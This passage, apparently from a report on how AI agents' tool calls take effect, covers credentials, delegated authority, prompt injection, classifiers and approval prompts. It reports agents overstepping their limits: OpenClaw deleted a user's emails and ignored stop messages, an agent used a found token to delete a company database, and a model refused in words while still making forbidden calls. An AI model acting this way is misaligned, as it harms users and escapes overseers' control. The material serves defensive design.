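*Immediate deletion* leaves no time to cancel. A shell command that deletes a file usually bypasses the recycle bin, so the data can be recovered only from another copy.

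A database change may not take effect as soon as the command runs. Most databases let software group changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect only when the software sends a COMMIT command. Suppose an agent deletes every customer record inside a transaction, and the database reports 40,000 rows deleted. The transcript suggests that the records are gone, but if the harness crashes before sending COMMIT, the database discards the change and all the records remain. The deletion happens only when the database accepts the COMMIT. However, many database tools commit automatically after every command, in which case the deletion command alone removes the records. The transcript may not show which mode was in use.

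*Staged deletion* hides the data first and destroys it later. A storage service might make a deleted folder unavailable immediately but keep it for 30 days in case the customer wants it back. Any outage therefore starts a month before the data is permanently lost. Both follow automatically from the same accepted request, so they have the same point of action but different points of no return.

With *delayed deletion*, nothing changes until the scheduled date, as with the files scheduled for deletion on Friday night. If a provider accepts a request to close an account in 14 days, the customer can use the account as usual until then and can still cancel the request.

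The receiving system's reply can help distinguish these cases. In HTTP, the protocol that web services use, the code 202 means that the server has accepted a request but hasn't finished processing it, while 204 means that the request succeeded and there is nothing further to return. If the harness turns both into the word "success", neither the model nor anyone reading the transcript can tell which code came back. A provider may also delay deletions that customers make on its website but immediately carry out those requested by other software. Agents often make requests the second way, so a waiting period that an employee remembers from the website may not apply.

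Backups can make a deletion at least partly reversible. If a firm made a backup at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the firm can restore most of the data but may lose 15 hours of changes. If the backups were in the same storage and the request deleted them too, all the data is lost. Restoring a setting may not reverse the effects of the change. Meta could close the access that its employee had opened, but it couldn't undo whatever people had already seen.

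The best outside record of a system change is usually the cloud provider's audit log, which typically gives the time, the operation, the affected resource and the credential used. A single computer may keep only a list of recent commands, which an agent that can delete other files can often delete too.

### Deployments

*Deployment* means putting new code into use. Most developers manage their code with Git, a program that tracks changes. A *commit* saves a set of changes in the copy on the developer's or agent's own machine. A *push* uploads commits to a shared copy on a code host such as GitHub, usually to a *branch*, which is a separate line of work. A *merge* adds the branch's changes to the main version. A *build* then turns the code into a program that can run, and a *release* makes that program available to users.

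If people carry out each deployment step by hand, the point of action is when the publishing system accepts the release command. Many firms instead use an automatic *pipeline*, which builds, tests and releases the code whenever the main version changes. This moves the point of action back to the merge, when the change enters the main version. Suppose an agent merges a faulty change at 14:00 and the pipeline takes 12 minutes. If the firm shuts the agent down at 14:05, users still get the faulty version at 14:12 unless someone also stops the pipeline.

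The point comes earlier still, at the push, if the firm lets the agent push directly to the main version. It comes later if the pipeline waits for a person to approve the release. A merge that is harmless at one firm can therefore be a live release at another, and only the pipeline's settings at the time will show which it was.

A failed test could still prevent the release after the merge. If the tests pass, the merge is still the point of action, because the tests run without anyone's involvement. A bank can likewise accept a payment and later stop it in a fraud check.

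Pushing to a branch can also have effects before any release. Pipelines often test every pushed branch, using test scripts stored in the branch itself. If an agent changes one of those scripts, the pipeline may run the changed version before a reviewer sees it, possibly with access to the firm's passwords. A push to a public repository publishes everything in the commits. A password in those commits stays in the history even if a later commit removes it, and other people may already have copied it.

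After a bad release, a firm can often *roll back*, which means returning to the previous version. This repairs a broken web page within minutes, but it doesn't retrieve emails the new code sent, restore data the code deleted, or remove a program from the computers of people who downloaded it. Each of these effects becomes irreversible at a different time, usually some time after the release.

Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents and history, which an investigator can use to establish exactly which code the pipeline released. The author's name and the time in a commit are much less reliable, because the person making the commit can set them to anything. The code host's records of pushes and merges are better evidence, since they show which account made the change and when the host received it.

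### When the reply is lost

If the harness sends the bank a request to pay £1,840 and receives no reply within 30 seconds, the request may never have arrived, the bank may still be processing it, or the bank may have made the payment and its reply may have been lost. The harness has no information that distinguishes these cases. Sending the request again could therefore result in a second payment, but without a retry the payment may never be made.

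Email engineers met this problem decades ago. *Duplicate messages and SMTP* (Partridge, 1988) describes a gap between the receiving server accepting a message and the sender getting the 250 reply. If the connection fails during that gap, both computers hold a copy and both will try to deliver it. The gap could be long. In *Re: Processing after the end of DATA* (2010), a contributor to the ietf-smtp mailing list recalls that servers did so much work after receiving a message that senders gave up waiting and sent it again later.

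SMTP reduces the risk but can't remove it. Klensin recommends that the sender wait at least 10 minutes for the final 250 reply, longer than for any other reply, and requires the receiving server to answer as quickly as it can. If the reply still doesn't come, the sender tries again. Retrying is sensible for email, where a duplicate is usually a nuisance and a lost message may be serious, but a duplicate payment and a lost payment are both bad.

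An *idempotency key* makes it safe to try again. It is a value that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiving system carries out repeats of it only once. Here is the supplier payment with a key, in an invented format:

```http
POST /payments
Idempotency-Key: invoice-2217-payment-1

{
  "payee_account": "EXAMPLE-4471",
  "amount": 1840,
  "currency": "GBP"
}
```

The bank's software checks whether it has already stored this key. It hasn't, so it makes the payment and saves the key with its reply, which includes the reference P-90313. If that reply gets lost, the harness sends exactly the same request again, and the software finds the key and returns the saved reply without making another payment. If the first request never arrived, the software doesn't find the key when the harness resends the request, so it makes the payment. The harness can therefore resend the request without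 knowing which message was lost.

The receiving system must save the key and the payment together, because a crash between the two could leave a payment with no key to block the next attempt. If a repeat arrives while the first request is still in progress, the system must wait or return an error. It should also refuse a request that reuses a key with a different amount. Many systems delete old keys, sometimes after only a day, so a retry the following week could pay the supplier again.

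When an agent makes a payment, both the harness and the model can retry. If the harness resends the request, it can reuse the key. But if it reports a timeout to the model, the model may produce a new tool call with a new call identifier. A harness that builds its keys from call identifiers will then send a new key, and the bank will treat the request as a separate payment. Building the key from the invoice number prevents this, even after a crash or restart that erases the conversation. The firm must then allow for intentional second payments on the same invoice, such as instalments, which is why the key above ends in `payment-1`.

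Some operations are safe to repeat without an idempotency key. Pushing the same Git commit a second time doesn't change the repository, because the host already has it. Solana won't carry out the same signed transfer twice, so a wallet can safely resend it. But if the wallet signs a new transfer while the first is still valid, the network may carry out both.

Ordinary email and most web forms offer no idempotency key that an agent can set, so the harness or a person has to check whether the action already happened before trying again, for example by searching the Sent folder or the bank's list of payments. AI Village's agent made this kind of check when it noted that its Sent folder still held 58 messages. The check is less reliable for slower systems, since a payment the bank is still processing may not be on the list yet.

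## Whose authority a tool call carries

The bank that receives the request to pay invoice 2217 can't see the conversation that led to it. The request contains an account number, an amount and a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that a receiving system accepts as proof of authority. If the credential is valid and covers the payment, the bank will normally pay, regardless of why the model made the request.

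### What the receiving system checks

A system that receives a request checks whose credential it carries (*authentication*) and whether that credential allows the operation (*authorisation*). A credential's *scope* is the set of operations and resources it allows. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) compares such checks to a guard at a door who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. The match does not depend on why the visitor wants to enter.

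Suppose the assistant calls `send_payment` because a manager asked it to, and on another day makes the same call because a fraudster hid an instruction in an invoice. The bank receives the same request with the same credential both times. It may run fraud checks, such as flagging a payee the firm has never paid, but those checks compare the payment with earlier ones and don't use what the model read.

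Because the harness adds the credential, the call doesn't show on whose authority the payment was made. The same `send_payment` call could go out with a clerk's key, which allows payments up to £2,000, or with the finance director's, which has no limit. Finding out which key was used requires checking the harness's settings or the bank's records.

### How an agent comes to hold authority

The simplest way to give an agent authority is to let it use its user's session. When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a *session cookie*, a token that the browser sends with every later request so that the person doesn't have to keep entering the password. If an agent then operates that browser, the browser sends the same cookie with the agent's requests, so the site treats them as the user's and lets the agent do everything the user can do there. Much the same happens when someone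 gives an agent a password and it logs in itself, or when a coding agent runs commands under a developer's account on a laptop.

A firm can instead give the agent a *service account*, which belongs to software rather than a person. An administrator creates it, chooses its permissions and stores its key where the harness can read it. The receiving system can then tell the agent's requests from the staff's. But if several employees share the agent, all their requests arrive under one name, and an employee who can't open the payroll file may be able to get its contents by asking the agent. Cloud providers offer a variant called a *role*, a set of permissions that software takes on temporarily. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role for an outage involving its coding agent Kiro.

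To set up a *delegated token*, the user logs in to the receiving system and approves a limited set of operations, and the system issues a token that permits only those operations. The user can later cancel the token without changing the password. This gives the user more control than sharing a session, if the receiving system offers narrow enough permissions.

An agent sometimes gains authority that nobody decided to give it, by finding a credential on the machine. Developers often leave keys in settings files, scripts and command histories, and an agent with a shell tool can read them. It might try a command, get a "permission denied" error, search the files for another way and find a key. The model puts the key in its next command, and the receiving system accepts it because it can't detect that the developer meant the key for something else. A coding agent used a token it had found to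 delete a database belonging to the software company PocketOS. A key found this way also ends up in the transcript, and so in the model provider's systems, unless the provider runs neither the model nor the harness.

### Agents in US bank accounts

Sharing passwords with AI agents became a public dispute in October 2026, when the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. The reporter, Madison Mills, said in the CBS News interview *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many customers had given an agent their username and password. The banks had not vetted these agents, and bank terms of service generally require customers to log in themselves.

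A correct password shows only that whoever is logging in has it. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), a senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble distinguishing an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue. Some customers connect their agents through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps. Plaid either takes the customer's login details or sends the customer to the bank's own site to approve access, so a connection through Plaid may still use a shared password.

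Much of the coverage calls the agents "unauthorized", which can mean that the bank had not approved them or that they exceeded their customers' instructions. Mills told CBS that most were following instructions, though without the bank's permission, and that they were not hacking or emptying accounts. She also reported evidence that agents had done things their users had not approved, such as calling a bank to complain without asking the account holder. David Sacks, whom CBS identifies as the White House AI czar, thought most of the activity involved shared passwords and was "in no way" a cyberattack.

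The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is weaker than the evidence that customers shared passwords. It comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited by Axios, as Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says* notes. Morgan Stanley told CBS that it had seen no unauthorised agent activity. A bank's records couldn't easily settle the question either, because they can show that an account made a transfer but not what the customer had told the agent to do.

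Several banks responded by blocking agents or limiting them to read-only access. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in but lets them read data through approved data-sharing companies. The broker Charles Schwab plans connections through the Model Context Protocol that would let an agent see balances but not move money, and it would enforce this limit with its own permissions. Some banks have also changed their terms, and Wells Fargo and Citi now hold customers responsible for an agent's mistakes, according to Blaze Media (2026).

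### Least privilege and complete mediation

Banks that offer read-only access apply what Saltzer and Schroeder called *least privilege*: every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The supplier-payment assistant needs to read invoices and pay approved suppliers. If it runs with the finance director's login, it can also add new payees and raise the spending limit, so it could misread an invoice and send any amount to anyone. With the narrower permissions, the worst result is a wrong payment to an approved supplier. Saltzer and Schroeder add that least privilege leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. If money goes to an unapproved payee, the firm can rule out an assistant that had no power to pay one.

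Limiting permissions to what a task needs is harder for an agent than for ordinary software, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will take. People tend to grant broad access so that the agent doesn't get stuck. A firm can correct this later by checking which permissions the agent has used over, say, three months and removing those it hasn't used. Some of the removed permissions will turn out to be needed at the end of the financial year, so the firm also needs a quick way to restore them.

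A list of permissions may not show everything an agent can do. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. Answering that means checking whether O'Hara can open the file, change the list of people who can, or change who controls that list. Similarly, an agent that can't open the payroll folder but can edit its sharing settings could give itself access with one tool call and read the folder with a second.

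*Complete mediation* is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Suppose the harness checks each `send_payment` call against a spending limit, but the agent also has a shell tool and can read the bank key. The agent can then send a payment request directly to the bank, bypassing the harness's limit. A limit enforced by the bank would apply to both routes, because every payment has to pass through the bank.

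Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the firm withdraws an employee's payment rights at noon, but the assistant holds a token in her name that is valid until five, the assistant may be able to keep making payments until then. Tokens that expire after a few minutes shorten this period, but the harness has to renew them more often.

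### The confused deputy

A system that checks every request can still approve one it should have refused, if the program making the request holds authority from more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, and the company had given it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

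The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the company's authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using. He also points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became unsafe when the company gave the compiler a new permission. Adding a permission to an agent can likewise make any of its existing tools unsafe.

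The payment assistant can become a confused deputy when a supplier's email says its bank details have changed. The firm has authorised the assistant to make payments, while whoever sent the email has authority only to request one. If the model copies the new account number into a tool call, the bank receives a valid request from the firm. Similarly, in EchoLeak, the attacker had no access to the employee's inbox, but Copilot did, and it followed the attacker's instructions.

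Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file unless the user already had one. Similarly, a payment tool could accept a reference to an approved supplier, issued by the accounts department, instead of an account number. If the model then read fraudulent account details, it could not use the tool to pay into those accounts.

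Even then, an email could lead the model to pay the wrong approved supplier, or to pay the right one twice. Hardy's deputy, a compiler, was also easier to fix. A programmer can rewrite a compiler so that it always uses the user's authority for the user's file. But a model receives its user's request and the supplier's email as parts of the same text, and no rule in the software guarantees that it will treat them separately.

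### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can also cause a forbidden result using only operations it is permitted to perform. Suppose an assistant may read the payroll file to answer managers' questions and may send email to suppliers. If it reads the file and then emails the salaries to a supplier, the file store approves a valid read and the mail server accepts a valid message. Neither system has information about the other's part, and the firm never granted or refused permission for the combination.

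Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* relays a Reuters finding that Meta staff had raised concerns about Muse, the company's personal agent, including a case in which it sent a message containing random bank balances. The account is third-hand and doesn't identify the recipient. If the account is right, read-only access to bank accounts would not have prevented this, because the agent only needed to read the balances and send a message.

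Saltzer and Schroeder use the term *confinement* for letting a program use data while preventing it from releasing that data. They mention an early system, ADEPT, that tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and gave the file the highest classification among them. A harness could do something similar by blocking outside email once the agent has read the payroll file. But an agent that looked up one salary in the morning then couldn't email a supplier in the afternoon, unless the harness started a new session without the payroll data.

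Reviewing every combination of tools in advance is impractical. An agent with 30 tools has 435 possible pairs, not counting longer sequences or the arguments in each call. Even one tool can be a problem if the agent uses it repeatedly. A limit of £1,000 per payment won't stop an agent from transferring £5,000 in five payments, so the bank must also track the total over a period.

### Naming both the user and the agent

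Most services that issue delegated tokens use a standard called OAuth 2.0. To connect an assistant to a calendar, the harness sends the user's browser to the calendar company's login page, along with a list of the scopes it wants, such as `calendar.read`. Because the user logs in on that page, the assistant never receives the password. Once the user approves the list, the company gives the harness an access token. The harness sends the token with each request, and the calendar software checks that it covers the operation.

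The service decides how finely it divides its scopes. If a mail provider offers only one scope for both reading and sending, a user can't grant reading alone. A scope also covers a type of operation, not a purpose, so `payments:create` permits paying the wrong invoice as well as the right one.

If the harness simply reuses the user's token, the receiving system may be unable to tell the agent from the user. RFC 8693, an IETF standard from 2020, offers a solution. It describes how software can exchange one token for another and defines a field called `act`, short for "actor". Here are the main fields of an invented token for the payment assistant:

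```json
{
  "sub": "maria@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "https://bank.example",
  "scope": "payments:create"
}
```

The first line gives the subject, Maria, whose authority the request uses. The `aud` field names the bank as the intended recipient, and `scope` limits the token to creating payments. The `act` field identifies the agent using Maria's authority. Without it, the token would name only Maria. With it, the bank can apply a rule such as "Maria may pay up to £10,000, but her agent only up to £2,000".

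If the invoice agent passes the job to a second agent, the new token's `act` field can name the second agent as the current actor and list the first in a nested `act` field. Under the standard, receiving systems must base their decisions on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The bank also has to trust whoever issued the token, because the `act` field doesn't prove that Maria asked for this particular payment.

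### Identity standards in use and under discussion

OAuth scopes are in everyday use, but passing authority from agent to agent is much less settled. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes a person present to consent and a single handover from one application to one service. Agents may work for hours after the user has left and pass tasks to other agents. The paper warns that if developers apply OAuth to agents unchanged, an agent will either replay the user's token or hold a permanent key with overly broad access. RFC 8693 allows for a chain of actors, but *AI Identity* finds no widely deployed token format with a delegation chain that every service along the way can verify back to the original person.

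South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their credential would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has allowed the action. It would contain the agent's identity, properties and permissions, along with information about the user, and would have cryptographic signatures to prevent forgery. It would build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in.

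To show why a credential should describe an agent's limits, South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can process only text, but the portal treats it as having a doctor's full abilities and sends it a record that includes a video assessment. The agent produces a diagnosis without using the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credential had described the agent's limits, the portal could have requested a human review. This would require someone to describe those limits accurately and the portal to have a rule for handling them.

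Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes standard fields for an agent's identity and its chain of delegation. This is one person's proposal, despite the phrase "a standard extension" in the title.

UK regulators have begun asking for the same information without prescribing a format. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects financial firms to work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The government plans to consult on a "trust framework" that would include "Know Your Agent" identity protocols, according to the payment company GoCardless's *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026).

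### A card number and a bank mandate

A user could let an agent shop by pasting card details into the conversation and telling it to stay within a budget. The budget is then only an instruction to the model, which may misunderstand it or follow a prompt injection instead. According to Media Drum World, a card number has no built-in spending ceiling like the one a bank mandate can have. The card's credit limit still applies, but it is usually far higher than what anyone means to spend on one errand. South and colleagues recommend that a booking service store the card securely and enforce an explicit spending limit.

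A trial in the FCA's sandbox, a programme in which companies test products under the regulator's supervision, used a mandate instead. In November 2026, an AI agent belonging to the restaurant chain Papa John's took a customer's pizza order and paid from the customer's Lloyds Bank account through a connection provided by the payment company TrueLayer. Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) describes the payment as a *variable recurring payment*, an arrangement that lets a payment provider take repeated payments of different amounts from a bank account.

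The customer set up the mandate once, in the bank's own app, with a limit per transaction and per month. The bank checks every payment the agent initiates against these limits and declines any that exceed them, according to The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank*. The agent never receives a password, and the customer can cancel the mandate through the merchant or the bank.

Suppose a bank limits an agent's spending to £40 per transaction and £100 per month. A faulty agent could spend £100, and the bank would then decline every payment until the next month. With only the transaction limit, the agent could keep spending £40 at a time. The bank enforces both limits outside the harness, so neither a prompt injection nor a bug in the agent's software can raise them.

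The customer's group confirmed the order before the agent paid, according to TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*. The trial therefore did not test whether an agent can be trusted to choose. An agent that ordered the wrong pizzas could still pay for them if the price was within the limits.

TrueLayer says this was the first time an AI agent had paid a UK retailer this way. GoCardless had already claimed the UK's first bank-to-bank payment by an agent, a donation to the charity Trussell that it announced in September. Both claims can be true, since Trussell isn't a retailer. GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026) explains that donors typed their bank details into a secure form inside the chat, and the agent received only updates such as "payer confirmed". One token identified the business and stayed on its own systems, outside the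 model's input. A second, short-lived token worked only for the form. The agent could therefore help set up a payment but couldn't leak the credentials or the bank details.

According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), card companies plan to replace card details with single-purpose tokens for agents, on which the customer can set spending and usage controls. Mastercard and the payment company PayOS have completed a transaction with one such token, as Finextra's *PayOS and Mastercard complete milestone agentic payment transaction* reports. TrueLayer, which sells bank payments, argues in *Payment choice, not cards by default* that bank mandates are better because the bank rejects a payment over the limit at once, while a cardholder has to dispute it afterwards. This comparison is fair for a bare card number but much weaker for a token with an enforced limit.

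## Checks between the request and its execution

The harness can stop a bad call after the model writes it and before the function runs. It can validate the arguments, apply fixed policy rules, have a second model classify the call, or show an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow or refuse the call. The receiving system can then add its own limits or delays. For example, a bank can enforce a spending limit and stop a bad payment after the request has left the firm.

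Many people also rely on instructions that forbid the model from taking certain actions. An instruction affects only what the model writes, so if the model writes a forbidden call anyway, the instruction does not stop the harness from running it.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, posted that the AI agent OpenClaw had rapidly deleted emails from her inbox. She had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026). The same approach had worked well on a small test inbox.

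Yue's screenshot, which Willison describes, shows the agent running commands to clear out old mail. In a comment in one of them, the agent proposes to trash everything from before 15 February that isn't on a keep list. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, and at 6:02 and 6:03 told the agent to stop, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, killed the processes there. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

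Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces older material with a shorter version. Yue wrote that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result.

Her explanation is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't confirm it. The screenshot shows the commands and the ignored messages but not the compacted text, and Windows Central repeats her explanation without adding evidence. Confirming it would require the text that the harness sent to the model before and after compaction. Yue is right if the instruction is missing only from the later text, but if it appears in both, the model failed to follow an instruction it still had. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after her new messages. The harness may have held them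 back until a run of commands had finished, but the screenshot doesn't show whether it did.

Under either explanation, Yue relied on the model to follow her instruction. If the harness had required a click before every delete command, the emails would have stayed in the inbox even after the model lost the instruction.

### Instructions and refusals in words

Developers often write security rules as instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing guidance from a file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined 481 public files of this kind and found 870 security-related passages. Built-in controls could enforce only about 4–16% of them without extra code, depending on how closely the control had to match the rule. Neither the file nor the agent shows which rules the software enforces, so a developer can easily assume that a written rule is enforced. *Don't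 Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user complaints about rules that failed. In one, Claude Code made a commit despite a "never commit" rule, and in another it dropped the file's rules as a long session filled up.

Instructions can still change a model's behaviour considerably. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools that held sensitive data in six fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals. The models received requests they should have refused, many of them *jailbreaks*, which are worded to get around a model's safety training. With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs. Adding a paragraph that told it to check that each action was authorised raised the figure to 73%. The same addition raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 80% to 95% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 21% to 38%.

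The experiment mainly tested whether a model that refuses a request in words also refrains from making the tool call. Software checked every tool call against fixed definitions of what was forbidden and searched the model's final answer for refusal phrases. There were 17,420 runs in total, including 3,887 with harmless requests as a control. Even with the extra safety paragraph, 219 runs, about 5% of those in that condition, contained both a text refusal and a forbidden call. When the prompt instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

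These figures probably overstate how often a model's answer contradicts its actions. In most of the six fields, any call to a tool that read sensitive data counted as forbidden, and the software scored only the answer written after the last call. A model that looked up a record and then declined to share it would therefore count as contradicting itself. That case still matters to an investigator, because it shows that a model can answer "I can't help with that" after it has already made the call.

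### Validation and fixed rules

Unlike an instruction, the checks below can prevent a call from taking effect whatever the model has written.

| Check | Information it uses | How it typically fails | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument validation | The tool's name and arguments | Accepts a well-formed call with the wrong payee | An error message in the transcript |
| Policy rules | The call and any facts the rules mention | Nobody wrote a rule for this case | The rule and its result, if the harness logs them |
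| Classifier | The call and part of the conversation | Misjudges what the user agreed to | A verdict, sometimes with reasons |
| Approval prompt | Whatever the screen shows, plus what the person knows | The person clicks without reading | Who clicked and when |
| Receiving system | The request, the credential and earlier requests | Accepts a wrong request that is within its limits | An entry in its own log |

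Validation can go further than checking a call against its schema. Before paying invoice 2217, the harness can check that the invoice exists, is unpaid and is for £1,840. This would catch an extra zero or a second payment, but not a fraudulent invoice already entered in the firm's accounts.

Policy rules allow a call, block it or refer it to a person. Ordinary software applies them, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same result. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for such rules. In one example, an agent has to pay Apple but doesn't yet know the account number. Once a trusted tool has returned the number, the rules allow payments to that account only. If a prompt injection then leads the model to name another account, the software blocks the call.

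Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote and updated the rules for each task. An early version of the paper gives these overall results:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
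| None | 79.4% | 41.2% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 2.2% |
| Progent, without updating the rules | 70.1% | 3.8% |
| Removing tools the task doesn't seem to need | 66.0% | 8.4% |
| Screening tool results for injections | 37.1% | 7.6% |

Without attacks, the agent completed about three percentage points fewer tasks with Progent. That is three of the benchmark's 97 tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. The loss was larger when the rules were not updated, because an agent often learns which account or file it needs only partway through a task, which makes rules hard to fix in advance. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with Progent than without it, 61% against 53%. A later version of the paper reports that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

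The software enforced the rules strictly, but a model had written them, and a model can write a bad rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that when people write the rules by hand, Progent's guarantees hold only if those rules are correct and complete. EchoLeak was an attack on the text of an answer, and the paper also notes that rules about tool calls offer no protection against attacks of that kind.

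Blocking forbidden calls also doesn't seem to make models attempt fewer of them. In a third of their planned runs, Cartagena and Teixeira enforced rules that stopped forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. Under the ordinary prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the answer fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the rules, although the experiment was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 points. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to go along with it, but then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The rules blocked the requests, but without them there would have been no such controls.

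A refused call may be recorded in only one place. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a test in which a gate in front of a simulated service refused a coding agent's requests seven times during one task. The gate logged the attempt, but the service did not, because the requests never reached it. An investigator with only the service's log would conclude that the agent never made them.

### A second model as classifier

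Rules work badly when the right decision depends on what the user meant. For example, deleting a branch of code is fine if the user asked for it and harmful otherwise. Some harnesses therefore send the proposed call to a second model, which classifies it as acceptable or not.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes one such system. Calls that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without review by the classifier. The classifier reviews most other calls, including shell commands and web requests. Its input is the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations because they could sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and leaves out tool results because they may contain prompt injections. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier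 can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about the calls the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also increased the share of dangerous calls missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases Anthropic collected in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, the full system missed 5.7%.

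In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks a call, the harness returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and prompts the user, or ends the session if no user is available.

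Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result than Anthropic's 17%. In this outside test, auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios about running software systems. Many of these actions were file edits that auto mode permits without consulting the classifier. The testers deliberately made the user's permission ambiguous, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it suggests that Anthropic's figure would not hold for harder cases.

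### Approval prompts

A person can know things that no software has in its input. A manager who sees a proposed payment to a new account may remember that the supplier phoned that morning, or know that it never changes banks. She can also refuse a call that breaks no rule because she doesn't want it. An approval prompt also makes the agent wait, which Yue's messages failed to do.

One argument against frequent prompts is that people approve almost all of them. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March post, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that over one week the command-line version of Amazon's Kiro asked for approval before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests.

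A high approval rate can reflect careful review. If 97% of the proposed calls are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97% of them. To find out whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

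This is good evidence that repetition reduces attention, but it overstates how careless people are with their own systems. The testers worked in a test environment, so a wrong click couldn't destroy anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was making auto mode the default. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

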